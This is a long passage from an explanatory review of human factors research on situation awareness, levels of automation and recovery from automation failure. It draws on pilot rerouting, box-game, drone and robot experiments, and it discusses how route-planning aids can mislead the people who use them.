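Critics of SAGAT object that it tests memory and that stopping the simulation might change how people behave afterwards. A competing method, the Situation Present Assessment Technique (SPAM), leaves the displays visible and times people's answers. Endsley compared the two methods in a 2021 meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many earlier ones. She concluded that SAGAT did not rely too heavily on memory and that it detected differences in awareness more reliably, in 94 percent of cases against 64 percent for SPAM. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, found that methods that question people directly, particularly SAGAT,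 had the most extensive evidence of validity, but noted concerns about how practical SAGAT is to use.

A deeper objection is that awareness may not be a thing in the mind that a questionnaire can measure. *Situation Awareness* (2015), a commentary on Endsley's model, contrasts theories that focus on structures inside the mind with theories that treat the mind as a means of adapting to the demands of a situation. On the second view, a driver who checks the fuel gauge whenever it matters may be coping well, even if they can't give the reading with the display hidden. Other critics have called the concept circular, because a crash can be blamed on lost awareness when the only evidence of lost awareness is the crash. SAGAT partly avoids this problem by scoring the answers separately from the outcome.

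Researchers disagree about how well awareness predicts performance. They measure the association with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when awareness scores have no linear relationship with performance and 1 when they predict it perfectly. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, cite an average correlation of 0.46 from the 2021 meta-analysis and add that objective measures of awareness predicted performance in 89 percent of the studies.

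Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, object to how Endsley calculated these figures. Endsley counted a paper as fully predictive if at least one of its correlations was statistically significant, however many others were not. She then averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so.

The first rule makes success very likely. Suppose the true correlation is 0.29 and a study has 24 participants, the median in these papers. A single test then has about a 41 percent chance of reaching significance. With three tests, also the median, the chance that at least one succeeds is

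1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79.

So almost four in five such papers would receive full marks, even though each test fails more often than it succeeds.

The second rule inflates the average, because in a small study only a large correlation can be significant. Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the papers and included all 241 correlations that the papers reported in detail. The average fell from 0.46 to 0.29, and 92 percent of the correlations were below Endsley's average. The true figure may be lower still, since 14 of the papers mentioned a total of 139 further results without giving their size.

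*The validity of situation awareness for performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2022), a later and full meta-analysis by the same group, combined 678 correlations from 77 papers and found an average of 0.26. The square of a correlation is the share of variation it accounts for, so 0.26 accounts for about 7 percent of the differences in performance, compared with 21 percent for 0.46. Individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, so awareness scores are a decent guide to performance in some tasks but useless in others.

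Endsley's main reply is that not every kind of awareness should matter for every kind of performance. Knowing the fuel level should help a driver choose a detour, but it won't help them stay in lane. If researchers average the correlations between fuel awareness and these two tasks, the result will look weak even though the theory is right about both. Endsley and Sasangohar say that the 2022 analysis ignored these logical links.

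This is a reasonable point about averages, but it doesn't justify using significance to decide which correlations are relevant. Doing so makes any result that contradicts the theory irrelevant by definition. Researchers should instead say in advance which SAGAT questions ought to predict which outcomes. Endsley and Sasangohar repeat the figure of 0.46 in their 2025 article without answering the objection about filtering, so the lower figures are the better guide for now.

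A low correlation can also hide a curved relationship, such as the one Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) found between teams' awareness and their performance in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*. In the river example, learning that the bridge may be closed could change a driver's choice, while learning the fuel level to the nearest tenth of a liter would not. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and again found a moderate positive association between awareness and performance. The association is probably real, but it is too weak for researchers to assume that a design which raises awareness scores will also improve recovery.

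### Does losing awareness cause the slow recovery?

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that awareness makes people recover quickly. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, state the causal claim that more automation leads to worse performance after a failure because people lose awareness. The 1995 results fit that claim, but they would also fit if automation both lowered awareness and deprived people of practice, and only the lack of practice slowed their recovery.

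Statistical adjustment can't fully solve this. Researchers could check whether the difference in recovery shrinks once they take SAGAT scores into account. But people who are good at navigation will probably both score higher and recover faster, so awareness could look like the cause when the cause is ability. Timing is also a problem, because in their 1997 experiment Kaber and Endsley measured awareness in some trials and staged failures in others. This keeps the questions from alerting people to a coming failure, but it means nobody knows what a participant understood when the automation stopped.

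A better test would change awareness directly, while leaving the level of automation alone. Suppose that all participants first practice choosing routes until they reach the same standard. Half then choose routes themselves for an hour, and half use full automation. The expert system fails for everyone, under one of three conditions chosen at random:

- **No help.** The screen goes blank and the driver has to choose a road.
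- **Briefing.** Just before the driver has to choose, they get a short summary of the roads, the closure risks and the fuel. A few questions confirm that both groups now understand the situation equally well.
- **New map.** The failure comes at the start of a journey in an unfamiliar area, so nothing that either group learned about the old roads is of any use.

The invented figures below show how much longer the automation group would take to decide than the manual group.

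| Condition | If awareness is the cause | If something else is the cause | If both contribute equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 12 seconds | 12 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Briefing | 0 seconds | 12 seconds | 6 seconds |
| New map | 0 seconds | 12 seconds | 6 seconds |

The "something else" could be recent practice or a weaker sense of agency, and ratings of control after each trial would help distinguish them. The briefing also needs a control, because any message might make an inattentive driver more alert. Some participants should get an equally long message about something irrelevant, such as the weather in another country. The experimenters should record both which road each driver chooses and how quickly they choose it.

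Such an experiment would have to be much larger than usual. A study needs about 115 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26 at the usual significance level. That is almost five times the median sample size in the papers that Bakdash and colleagues reanalyzed. Comparing six groups could require even more people.

If a briefing closed the gap, a carmaker could let the computer choose the route and focus on designing a good handover display. Otherwise, drivers would need to keep making some of the decisions themselves or practice them regularly.

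## Did follow-up experiments by the same researchers agree?

Endsley later tested levels of automation with David Kaber, an industrial engineer, and their results only partly agreed with the 1995 study. People again recovered better when they had kept some of the work. But in the experiment that came closest to separating the choice from the action, people benefited from keeping the action rather than the choice, and they understood the situation better when the computer made the choice.

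### Boxes moving toward a deadline

The experiment used a computer game in which colored boxes of different sizes moved toward the center of a screen at different speeds. Players earned a reward for each box they eliminated and were penalized for each one that reached the center, or "expired". A partly eliminated box earned nothing. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so players needed a strategy for deciding which ones to give up.

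A made-up screen with three boxes shows the problem. Players gain a box's points if they eliminate it in time and lose the same number if it expires.

| Box | Time needed to eliminate it | Time until it expires | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 seconds | 6 seconds | 5 |
| Blue | 3 seconds | 10 seconds | 3 |
| Green | 6 seconds | 12 seconds | 8 |

Eliminating all three would take 13 seconds, which is too long. A player who takes the most urgent box first clears red and blue, runs out of time on green, and scores 5 + 3 − 8 = 0. A player who skips blue scores 5 + 8 − 3 = 10. In the ten-level scheme, thinking up these plans is generating, settling on one is selecting, and eliminating the boxes is implementing.

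*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) does not count as a replication, because it is a longer account of the experiment Kaber and Endsley described in 1997. In that experiment, thirty university students each completed four ten-minute trials. In two of the trials, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for a minute each time. In the other two, the screen froze three times for SAGAT questions.

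Thirty students had two failure trials each, for a total of 60 across the ten levels, or six per level if the researchers spread them evenly. Any comparison between two levels therefore rests on very few people, and the broad patterns are more reliable than the exact ranking.

While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes at the two levels where the computer helped only with eliminating them. Under action support, the student and the computer eliminated boxes together. Under batch processing, the student queued boxes for the computer to eliminate. Students let the most boxes expire when they had no help.

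Students dealt with fewer boxes when they and the computer both came up with options, and the 1999 paper reports that this joint arrangement did worse than either the person or the computer generating options alone. In 1997, Kaber and Endsley suggested that having to think up strategies may have overloaded people. This can't be the whole explanation, because students dealt with the most boxes under action support and batch processing, where they thought up every strategy themselves. The extra burden may instead come from comparing the computer's ideas with one's own.

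If so, route advice can have the hidden drawback of slowing a driver's decision. Suppose a driver has already decided to take the motorway when the screen recommends the bridge. The driver then has to work out whether the computer has information they lack, which takes longer than following either their own plan or the computer's.

The size of this drawback depends on the measure. Under automated decision making, the student and the computer both proposed options and the computer chose. Students dealt with fewer boxes at that level than under batch processing, but it was also one of the two levels with the fewest expired boxes. They may have caught more of the urgent boxes despite clearing fewer overall.

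### Students recovered better when they had kept acting

After each failure, the researchers measured how long students took to regain control and how many boxes they then dealt with by hand. Students did better if they had been helping to eliminate the boxes before the failure.

Kaber and Endsley single out batch processing and automated decision making as the two levels with poor recovery. The computer had the final choice in automated decision making, but students made all the decisions in batch processing. They thought up the plan, chose the boxes and put them in order, and the computer only carried out their instructions. Their poor recovery is hard to reconcile with the idea that making decisions protects people.

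The 1995 experiment could not have revealed this problem, because none of its five levels separated deciding from acting. Some of the benefit that Endsley and Kiris found at the intermediate levels could therefore have come from operators carrying out actions themselves. It is harder to explain the whole benefit that way, because the computer both decided and acted under automation by consent and automation subject to veto, yet the intermediate levels as a group still led to better recovery than full automation. Acting could explain the whole difference only if most of the group's advantage came from decision support.

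Batch processing also shows why designers shouldn't choose a level of automation by how well it works under normal conditions. It was among the best levels while the automation was running and among the worst after a failure. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes this as a general trade-off. People benefit most when the computer takes over carrying out actions, but only under normal conditions, and this makes recovery from a failure worse.

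Losing the action may not be the real cause, however. Kaber and Endsley attribute the two poor results to lining up boxes in advance, which they say drew students' attention to the future. In the example, a student who has queued red and green will start looking at the boxes that come next. If the computer stops two seconds into the work on red, red needs two more seconds of work and expires in four, so the student has two seconds to notice the failure, find red again and resume work. A student who had been eliminating red by hand would already be looking at it.

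This explanation fits the fact that the two levels Kaber and Endsley single out are the ones with a queue. If losing the action were enough to slow people down, supervisory control and full automation should have been at least as bad as batch processing, since the computer eliminated the boxes at those levels too. An extra level in which students pick one box at a time and the computer eliminates it immediately could help test this, because they would lose the action without having a queue to think about.

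For a driver, the equivalent of a queue is a route entered at the start of the journey. Someone who chose the bridge an hour ago and let the car drive made that decision, but may not know which junction comes next.

The failures in the game were also fairly mild. Students took over for three one-minute periods in each ten-minute failure trial, so they worked by hand 30 percent of the time. They had little chance to lose the skill, and after the first failure or two they had good reason to expect another. A driver whose car has chosen every route for a year gets no such practice or warning.

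### Understanding improved when the computer chose

The awareness results contradict the 1995 study more directly. In the box game, the levels of automation differed only on the SAGAT questions about comprehension, such as which boxes had priority and which were finished. Kaber and Endsley found that students understood more at levels where the computer made the choice or shared it with them, including full automation, than at levels such as manual control. In 1995, people had understood less under full automation than under manual control.

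Kaber and Endsley attribute this result to students having less time to look at the boxes when they had to choose as well as plan. The 1999 paper supports this explanation by reporting a lower workload when the computer chose. The two experiments may have put people under different amounts of pressure. A driver with several minutes to compare three roads is not overloaded, so a computer that makes the choice mainly gives them less reason to think. A dispatcher sending out 20 vans while new orders keep arriving might understand the overall picture better if a computer assigned some of the vans.

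Researchers could check this by adding time pressure to the car navigation task, which should shrink or even reverse the loss of awareness. Slowing down the boxes should have the opposite effect.

Automated decision making was among the best levels for understanding but among the worst for recovery. This seems to conflict with the idea that people recover slowly because they have lost awareness. The evidence is not decisive, because the researchers measured awareness and recovery in separate trials, and the automation might have affected students differently in each. Still, a carmaker that had tested only awareness would have picked a level from which people recovered badly.

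### Taking turns with the automation

In a later experiment, reported in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) had participants perform a control task and a monitoring task at the same time. Automation of the control task switched on and off, an arrangement known as adaptive automation, and was on for 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time. The researchers compared these schedules with fully manual and fully automated control. Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, apparently covers the same experiment. In the dissertation, 30 participants watched gauges as their second task, and the automation had five levels, from batch processing to full automation.

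Batch processing gave the best performance on the main task, much as it had in the box game when nothing went wrong. Awareness was higher at the intermediate levels. This fits the usual argument for intermediate automation better than the earlier result did, because full automation had also been good for understanding in that experiment.

But the higher awareness did not come with better performance or a lower workload. The workload result is a problem for Kaber and Endsley's 1997 explanation. If people understand more because they have less to do, the levels with higher awareness should also have felt easier.

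Workload depended mainly on how long the automation stayed on, and its level made little difference. Participants were also better at the monitoring task when the automation handled the main task for longer. This benefit doesn't show up in studies that measure only recovery. A driver who doesn't have to think about the route may be better at spotting cyclists, which could matter more on most days than responding quickly to a blank screen.

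Combining the best level of automation with the best schedule did not produce the best result. The dissertation reports that performance was best overall with the automation on all the time, but batch processing, the best level, performed better on a different schedule. Kaber and Endsley still regard the results as support for both intermediate levels and adaptive automation, which they say have different benefits.

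The experiment offers little evidence about recovery from expert-system failure, because the returns to manual control were scheduled. Taking over at a planned time is easier than taking over when the system has just failed.

### Pilots and a late change of runway

The MD-11 cockpit study should have been a better guide to route decisions than either of these tasks. Kaber described the plan in a 2000 report to NASA. Private pilots from around Starkville, Mississippi, would fly a re-creation of the Cali flight in a simulator, using one of five levels of automation. Close to landing, they would learn that the runway had changed and would have to revise their approach under time pressure. The researchers would measure how long this took, how many programming errors the pilots made, and their awareness and workload. A second study would test airline pilots in Atlanta with a different scenario,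 because they already knew what had happened at Cali.

The project probably did produce results. *Effects of Modes of Cockpit Automation on Pilot Performance and Workload* (Gil, Kaber and colleagues, 2012) summarizes a 2003 study by Wright, Kaber and Endsley on how pilots deal with a revised approach. The paper doesn't link the study to the MD-11 project, but both have the same lead researchers and the same central event in their scenarios.

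According to this summary, more automation helped pilots perform better before the approach changed, while less automation helped them stay aware of the situation and deal with the change. Pilots with more automation also put less emphasis on accurate planning beforehand and relied more on data stored in the flight computer.

Kaber and other colleagues found something similar in a 2009 simulator study in which pilots were cleared to land on a different runway. Pilots who had been using the flight computer had a lower workload than those who had used less automation, but they were more likely to forget critical procedures and made more errors in controlling the flight path. Gil and colleagues point out that in some studies of this kind the more automated systems also had simpler displays, which may explain part of the difference in workload.

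These results support the general pattern of the 1995 study in a setting much closer to real route planning. However, the automation was still working, and the pilots had to change the plan it was following. Pilots with less automation had probably done more of both the planning and the flying, so the results don't show which helped them.

Inconsistent labels make this harder to interpret. Gil and colleagues call the flight computer high-level automation, but the MD-11 project classed programming a flight plan into that computer as decision support, the fifth of the ten levels. Some of the pilots who coped less well with the change may therefore have chosen the original plan themselves. If so, their experience would resemble that of the students who queued up boxes.

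Gil and colleagues' own experiment is the one most like the river example. Airline pilots in a simulator were on their way to Reno, Nevada, when a thunderstorm forced them to find a new route without using too much fuel. In every trial, the first route that air traffic control sent them broke a weather or fuel limit, so they had to reject it and replan. They had one of three kinds of help:

- the first showed the points a route could pass through, and the pilot had to build the route, calculate the fuel and enter the plan by hand;
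- the second offered several complete routes for the pilot to choose from and load;
- the third proposed the best route, which the pilot only had to check and confirm.

The third kind of help is close to automation by consent. The researchers expected it to reduce workload and improve performance, and the results generally supported this. The comparison wasn't quite even, because pilots had 60 or 80 nautical miles of flying in which to replan with the first kind of help, but only 10 or 13 with the third. The experiment adds to the case for automating route planning on an ordinary flight, but it didn't include a failure of the planning tool, so it doesn't show how pilots would have managed one halfway around the storm.

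### Was it deciding or acting?

The table compares the experiments with known results on awareness or recovery.

| Experiment | Who decided | Who acted | What went wrong | Awareness | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car navigation, 1995 | The person at the two lowest levels, the computer at the rest | Whoever decided | The expert system failed | Understanding was worse with automation | Worse after full automation than after intermediate levels |
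| Moving boxes, 1997 and 1999 | The person, the computer or both | The person, the computer or both | The automation stopped for a minute at a time | Understanding was better when the computer made or shared the choice | Better when the person had been acting |
| Approach revision, 2003 | Probably the pilot, more so with less automation | The pilot, more so with less automation | The plan had to change | Better with less automation | Better with less automation |
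| Control task with monitoring, 2004 | The person, the computer or both | The person, the computer or both | Nothing; control switched on a schedule | Better at intermediate levels | No failure to recover from |

Only the box game varied deciding and acting separately, and its results suggest that acting matters more. Students who made all the decisions under batch processing still recovered poorly, so deciding was not enough to protect them. The queue leaves some doubt about why they recovered poorly.

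The game couldn't show whether acting alone is enough. None of the ten levels has the computer choose and the person carry out the choice, which is odd, because drivers do this whenever they follow a navigation device turn by turn. In the virtual city experiment by Bakdash and colleagues, people who operated the controls without choosing where to go learned little about the layout. They would probably have struggled to plan a new route, even if they steered well.

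The results may differ because people had to do different things after the help disappeared. In the game, students had to start eliminating boxes quickly, so it helped to have been doing that a moment earlier. In the car navigation task, people had to make a decision, and the researchers measured how long it took. Perhaps people recover best when they have kept doing the part of the job they will have to take over. None of these experiments tested that idea, but if it is right, deciding is a more important job than steering for a driver with a route aid, because the driver is already steering when the screen goes blank and only needs to know where to go.

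A direct test would split drivers in the car navigation task into two groups. One group would choose the route and let the car drive, while the other would drive along a route the computer chose. Half of each group would then choose the next road without help, and the other half would drive by hand. If the idea is right, each group should do better than the other at the task it had already been doing.

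## What happens when a planning aid suggests the route?

A planning aid can work properly and still propose a bad route, which the person using it then has to notice. Several research groups have studied this with people planning routes for aircraft, drones, astronauts and robots. In most of the experiments, computer-generated routes saved time or fuel. They also changed what people looked at before deciding. This change did little harm when the proposed route was good, but it may have led some experienced pilots to make a poor choice when the route was bad.

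### Thirty pilots and four storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute simulated flights around bad weather. The pilots had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours. They worked at a computer with a map of the current weather and a forecast for one hour ahead, and the computer calculated the fuel use and arrival time for any route they entered. Ten pilots used each version of the aid:

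- in the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another;
- in the on-request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them;
- in the automatic version, the computer proposed a route free of forecast turbulence and rain as soon as it detected a problem, and the pilot could still request or sketch others.

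All three versions left the choice to the pilot. The on-request and automatic versions would both count as decision support in the 1995 scheme, and they differ mainly in whether the pilot has to ask for advice.

The table shows how many pilots out of ten took the computer's proposed route or, on the second and fourth flights, went around the same side of the storm as that route. Pilots with the sketching version never saw the proposal.

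| Flight | The computer's route | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | Close to the northern edge of the storms | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | North of the storms, with tailwinds | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | East, between two severe storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | North of a single storm | 5 | 5 | 7 |

On the first flight, all 30 pilots went north of the storms, but most of those who sketched their own route stayed farther away. Layton and colleagues traced this to one navigation point, where the pilot could either turn towards the destination or continue along the storm's northern side. To choose the next point, the sketching pilots had to look at a close-up of the map, which showed how near the shorter path came to the forecast storm. Several then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved.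 Eighteen of the 20 pilots with the other two versions looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country, decided it looked fine and took it.

Either route was reasonable that day. The researchers had predicted before the experiment that pilots with automatic proposals would think less about uncertain forecasts, but they hadn't realized that this flight would test the prediction. They admit that they overlooked the uncertainty themselves, much as the pilots did.

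On the second flight, the computer's help was clearly useful. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south because the storm there looked smaller, and they ran into headwinds. Their routes took about eight minutes longer than the northern one and used about 3 percent more fuel. The computer always took the wind into account, but three pilots in the sketching group had never opened the wind display.

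### A proposal between two thunderstorms

The aid gave poor advice on the third flight. It treated the forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route through a gap between two large thunderstorms. Summer storms in Texas can grow quickly, and these two might have merged, so a western route was safer. One pilot with the sketching version chose the eastern route, compared with three who could request routes and four who received the proposal automatically.

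Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe the same study in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* and write that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The counts were four pilots and one. Suppose that five of the 20 pilots in those two groups would have taken the eastern route whichever version they used. A random division of the 20 would still have split those five four to one, or more unevenly, about 30 percent of the time. The third flight alone is therefore weak evidence that the automatic proposal misled anyone. The first flight makes that explanation more credible, because the difference in routes there was much too large to be explained by chance.

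Some of the pilots who accepted the poor route had considered alternatives first. With the automatic version, nine out of ten pilots worked out detailed routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three of those who could request routes. One pilot sketched a western route but rejected it because he found moderate turbulence on the last third of the flight. He then took the computer's eastern route, although he said afterwards that he preferred the western one. According to Layton and colleagues, several pilots similarly rejected the western route because of a single flaw and took the computer's route without considering how the storms beside it might develop.

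On this flight, the pilots with automatic proposals considered the most alternatives and also made the poor choice most often. The number of alternatives people consider is therefore a poor measure of how well they evaluate advice.

Sketching didn't guarantee a good route either. The one sketching pilot who went east chose each leg by steering away from the nearest storm and never compared whole routes. Another flew all the way around the eastern side of the weather, which used 24 percent more fuel than the western route. Layton and colleagues conclude that it is too simplistic to tell designers to limit automation so that people stay involved.

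The value of the automatic version depends on how often it is wrong and how serious its errors are. A rough estimate can take the second flight as a typical good day and the third as a typical bad one. On a good day, the automatic version saves four pilots in ten an eight-minute detour, an average of 3.2 minutes per flight. On a bad day, it sends three more pilots in ten between the storms. If one proposal in 100 is bad, then 100 flights save 99 × 3.2 ≈ 317 minutes and send an extra 0.3 flights between the storms. The airline would save about 18 hours of flying time for each additional flight sent between them. These numbers are very uncertain because each version had only ten pilots, but they show why an aid can look excellent in a test that contains no bad proposals.

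### Approving a route without understanding it

Automation by consent relies on the person to catch errors like this one. *Design and Evaluation of Path Planning Decision Support for Planetary Surface Exploration* (Marquez and Cummings, 2008) compares the automatic flight planner to this level of automation. The comparison is imperfect because Layton's pilots could also build their own route, but the experiment shows several ways someone can approve a plan without understanding it.

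On the first flight, one pilot asked the computer for a route and then checked its time and fuel. The route was shorter than the original and left plenty of fuel, so he took it. His check was sensible but limited, because the figures came from the same computer that had chosen the route and couldn't show that the storm might move. Similarly, a driver could check the arithmetic behind all three road scores and find no error, even if the closure figure on the screen was out of date.

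Pilots also tended to compare the proposal with the wrong route. Several started with the original one, which went through the storms and would make almost any detour look good. To judge a proposal properly, a pilot has to compare it with the best alternative, and a consent button doesn't provide one.

Even a pilot who fully understands a proposed route may approve a trade-off they wouldn't have chosen. On the fourth flight, the northern route was slightly quicker, but the storm was moving northeast. Ten of the 30 pilots went south, which took three more minutes and about 2 percent more fuel, because they wanted a wider margin. Layton and colleagues don't think either group was wrong. They argue that pilots need tools for building their own routes even if the computer suggests some, since pilots weigh fuel and safety differently.

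Frequent requests for approval can also overload operators. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* reports an experiment in which a computer prompted operators to consider new plans for a group of unmanned vehicles at one of three rates. When rapid replanning overloaded the operators, the whole system performed worse. Poor performance was also associated with disagreement about when to accept a prompt. An operator who has to consider a new plan every few seconds has little time to think about any of them, so asking for consent more often can reduce real supervision.

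### Drones and the cost of checking

*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarizes several years of US Air Force simulator studies. In one, people supervised one drone or three and planned routes at three levels of automation. They took longer at the high level because they checked the work of an aid they knew could be wrong, and the extra time cancelled the expected benefit of automation.

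These operators behaved more like good supervisors than the pilots who glanced at a national map did. But the effect of their delay would depend on whether the automation waits for consent or acts unless vetoed. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to check a route, and three drones need new routes at once. If the automation waits for consent, the last drone waits a minute for approval. If it acts unless vetoed within 30 seconds, two drones leave before the operator has finished checking their routes. A designer who wants careful checks therefore has to allow for the total time they take, especially if one person supervises several vehicles.

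Ruff and Calhoun recommend making the aid's reasoning quicker to inspect. Their later experiments suggest that designers should also be careful about giving each task its own level of automation. Operators first divided new photography tasks among the drones and then rerouted them, with a low or high level of automation for each step. They finished both steps faster when the two levels matched. In a follow-up with a heavier workload, some operators acted on a false belief about what the computer was set to do. A setting ideal for routing alone may therefore cause errors if the operator's previous task used a different one.

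Another of the Air Force experiments examined how operators find their bearings when they switch from one drone's camera to another's. An immediate switch was fastest. An animated view that rose high above the second drone and then came down to its camera took several seconds, but it helped operators make better decisions about where to point the camera next. The results favored a version that let operators look around from above before the view came down.

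Having some control may have improved awareness only by giving operators more time to look at the view from above. They could stay there as long as they liked, while the fully automatic version showed it for only two seconds. Ruff and Calhoun acknowledge that a longer automatic pause might work just as well.

### Planning a walk on the Moon

Marquez and Cummings studied a task in which a bad route requires extra physical effort. During the Apollo 14 mission in 1971, two astronauts tried to reach the rim of Cone Crater with only a laminated paper map. They lost track of where they were, their heart rates rose, and they needed extra rest stops. They gave up on reaching the rim to leave time for other goals.

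The researchers built a planning tool with terrain data from the same area. Participants planned a path from a start to a goal that passed through a marked region. The tool scored each path on factors such as distance, energy required or the angle of the sunlight. At the lower level of automation, participants placed every point on the path. At the higher level, they placed one point in the marked region, and the computer found the best-scoring path from the start through that point to the goal. They could edit the path afterwards in both cases.

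The higher level produced much better paths. If the best possible path scored 100, with lower scores being better, people using the lower level made paths scoring up to about 135, while those using the higher level scored only a few points above 100. They also finished about a minute and a half sooner. But Marquez and Cummings report that people using the higher level had lower situation awareness and showed automation bias.

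People who placed every point also tested their paths by moving a point and watching the cost change. Doing this teaches them which parts of a route matter. They may find, for example, that a detour around one slope saves a lot of energy while another makes hardly any difference. The higher level allowed the same experiments, but people have less reason to edit a path that is already good. Like the pilots who sketched their routes, the participants seem to have learned about the terrain as a by-product of work that the computer could do better.

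Time pressure changes this balance. Marquez and Cummings describe an experiment by Johnson and colleagues in which people had between 20 and 125 seconds to replan a route around danger zones. The most automated aid offered a complete but imperfect route that the person could modify. It helped most when people had less than 30 seconds. With more time, the difference between the aids shrank, and at around one minute people did worse with more automation. They also made fewer changes to the route when using the most automated aid. Perhaps a minute was enough to build a decent route by hand, but people with a ready-made one didn't use the time to improve it.

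They also describe an emergency-landing study by Chen and Pritchett, in which pilots planned with paper charts, with a computer tool, or with that tool preloaded with a plan. Pilots performed worst with the tool alone. They performed best when they adopted the loaded plan, but not significantly better than with charts. Some left a mediocre plan unchanged, and some accepted false information from the tool. Still, Chen and Pritchett favored loading a plan, because a few pilots had failed to produce an acceptable one in time. A poor suggestion may be better than no route if the person has only seconds to act.

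### A robot in someone else's home

If automation lowers awareness by giving people less to do, it might raise awareness in a task that already gives them too much. Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues (2021) reported this effect in *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver*, but the evidence for it is thin.

Twenty people, mostly from a Swedish university, played caregivers who used a remotely controlled robot to check on an older person, played by a small humanoid robot. With low automation, participants drove by pointing at a spot in the robot's video, and the robot slowed near obstacles. With high automation, they clicked on a destination and the robot planned the path. In the easy task, they had to find the older person, exchange greetings and drive back. In the harder task, they had to inspect the home, for instance to see whether the front door was closed, the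 tap was running, or something on the floor might cause a fall.

After each trial, the participants rated from 1 to 7 how many aspects of the situation they had concentrated on. In the easy task, the average was 3.63 when they drove and 2.79 when the robot planned the path. In the harder task, the average was lower when they drove (3.15) than when the robot planned the path (3.58). A plausible explanation is that driving kept people alert when they had little else to do, but took attention away from the inspection.

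However, this was the only one of three awareness scales on which the effect of automation depended significantly on the task. Concentrating on more things also may not mean understanding them better, since a confused person might do the same. The objects on the floor offer a more direct test. Nine of the 20 participants spotted the fall hazard with high automation, and eight did with low automation.

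The results for performance are just as ambiguous. Olatunji and colleagues conclude that less automation improved performance on the harder task. Participants rated themselves as more successful when they drove, but 10 completed the harder task that way and 11 completed it with high automation. Participants could also switch to driving during the high-automation trials, and 12 of the 20 did so, usually in the harder task. If someone drove for more than half of such a trial, the researchers counted it as a success for low automation.

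The box game had already provided tentative evidence that automation can help awareness in a crowded task. The robot study adds little to that evidence because its clearest result comes from people's opinions of their own attention.

### Why the same advice can help and mislead

A person who is well prepared for an aid to stop working can still be badly prepared for it to be wrong, as Manzey's students were with the less automated repair aids. To catch wrong advice, a driver needs evidence from another source and a reason to look at that evidence before choosing a road.

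Two hypothetical drivers, Anna and Ben, use the same route aid and make every decision themselves. Anna reads the latest closure reports and picks a road before looking at the aid's recommendation. Ben looks at the recommendation first, then checks the figures beside it. If the screen goes blank, both should cope fairly well, because both have been comparing roads all day. If the aid starts using an old closure figure, only Anna is likely to notice, because only she has seen the new one. Both drivers count as having decision support, so the level of automation doesn't predict which of them will notice the error.

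Wrong advice also directs the person's attention, which a blank screen cannot do. The pilots who received the eastern route had a finished plan before they had studied the storms. They looked for faults in the alternatives and kept the plan when they found some. If the computer had failed, they would have had to compare the two directions from scratch. Layton and colleagues never took the aid away, so their experiment doesn't show how well the pilots would have made that comparison.

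Anna's order of work has a drawback, because people who plan without help miss things. The sketching pilots who flew into headwinds would have benefited from seeing the northern route after sketching their own, since the eight-minute difference might have prompted them to check the winds. Sketching first would take longer than accepting a proposal, but the pilot would still benefit from the computer's search and would have his own route to compare with the result. This might not have helped the pilot who rejected his western route over some turbulence, since he made that poor choice with both routes on his screen.

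People who doubt their own knowledge may find it particularly hard to overrule the aid. Gruber's *The Effects of Mid-range Visual Anthropomorphism on Human Trust and Performance* (2018) cites an experiment by Kantowitz and colleagues in which drivers with low self-confidence accepted less accurate route information in an unfamiliar city.

### Does it help to show the reasons?

Designers often respond to these problems by adding explanations to the aid. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on this approach, about half of them in military settings. One display, for a robot that followed a squad of soldiers, showed the robot's remaining resources, its priorities, its projected resources, and the uncertainty of those projections.

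When people had to respond to a computer's proposals, showing them more about how it worked tended to improve their awareness and performance without adding to their workload. But the effects varied with the task and with how well the designers had built the information into the main display. Van de Merwe and colleagues also cite an earlier review which found that people didn't consistently perform better when they were shown more of this information.

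Better average performance doesn't settle whether explanations protect people from bad advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed correct advice in about 75 percent of trials and wrong advice in about 57 percent. Imagine an explanation so persuasive that both figures rise to 85 percent, and an aid that is right nine times out of ten. If there are two maneuvers to choose from, the share of good choices without the explanation is

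0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.43 ≈ 0.72,

and with it the share is

0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78.

People would make better choices overall but worse ones when the aid was wrong. An experiment on explanations therefore needs to include some wrong proposals and report their results separately. A useful explanation would lower the 57 percent without lowering the 75 percent much.

The content of the explanation matters a great deal. On the flight to San Antonio, the computer could have displayed a true statement that this was the shortest route with no forecast turbulence or rain. That would have made the route sound safer while omitting the dangerous assumption that the forecast was certain. The pilot needed to know about that assumption, and preferably also how close the route would come to the storms if they grew or moved.

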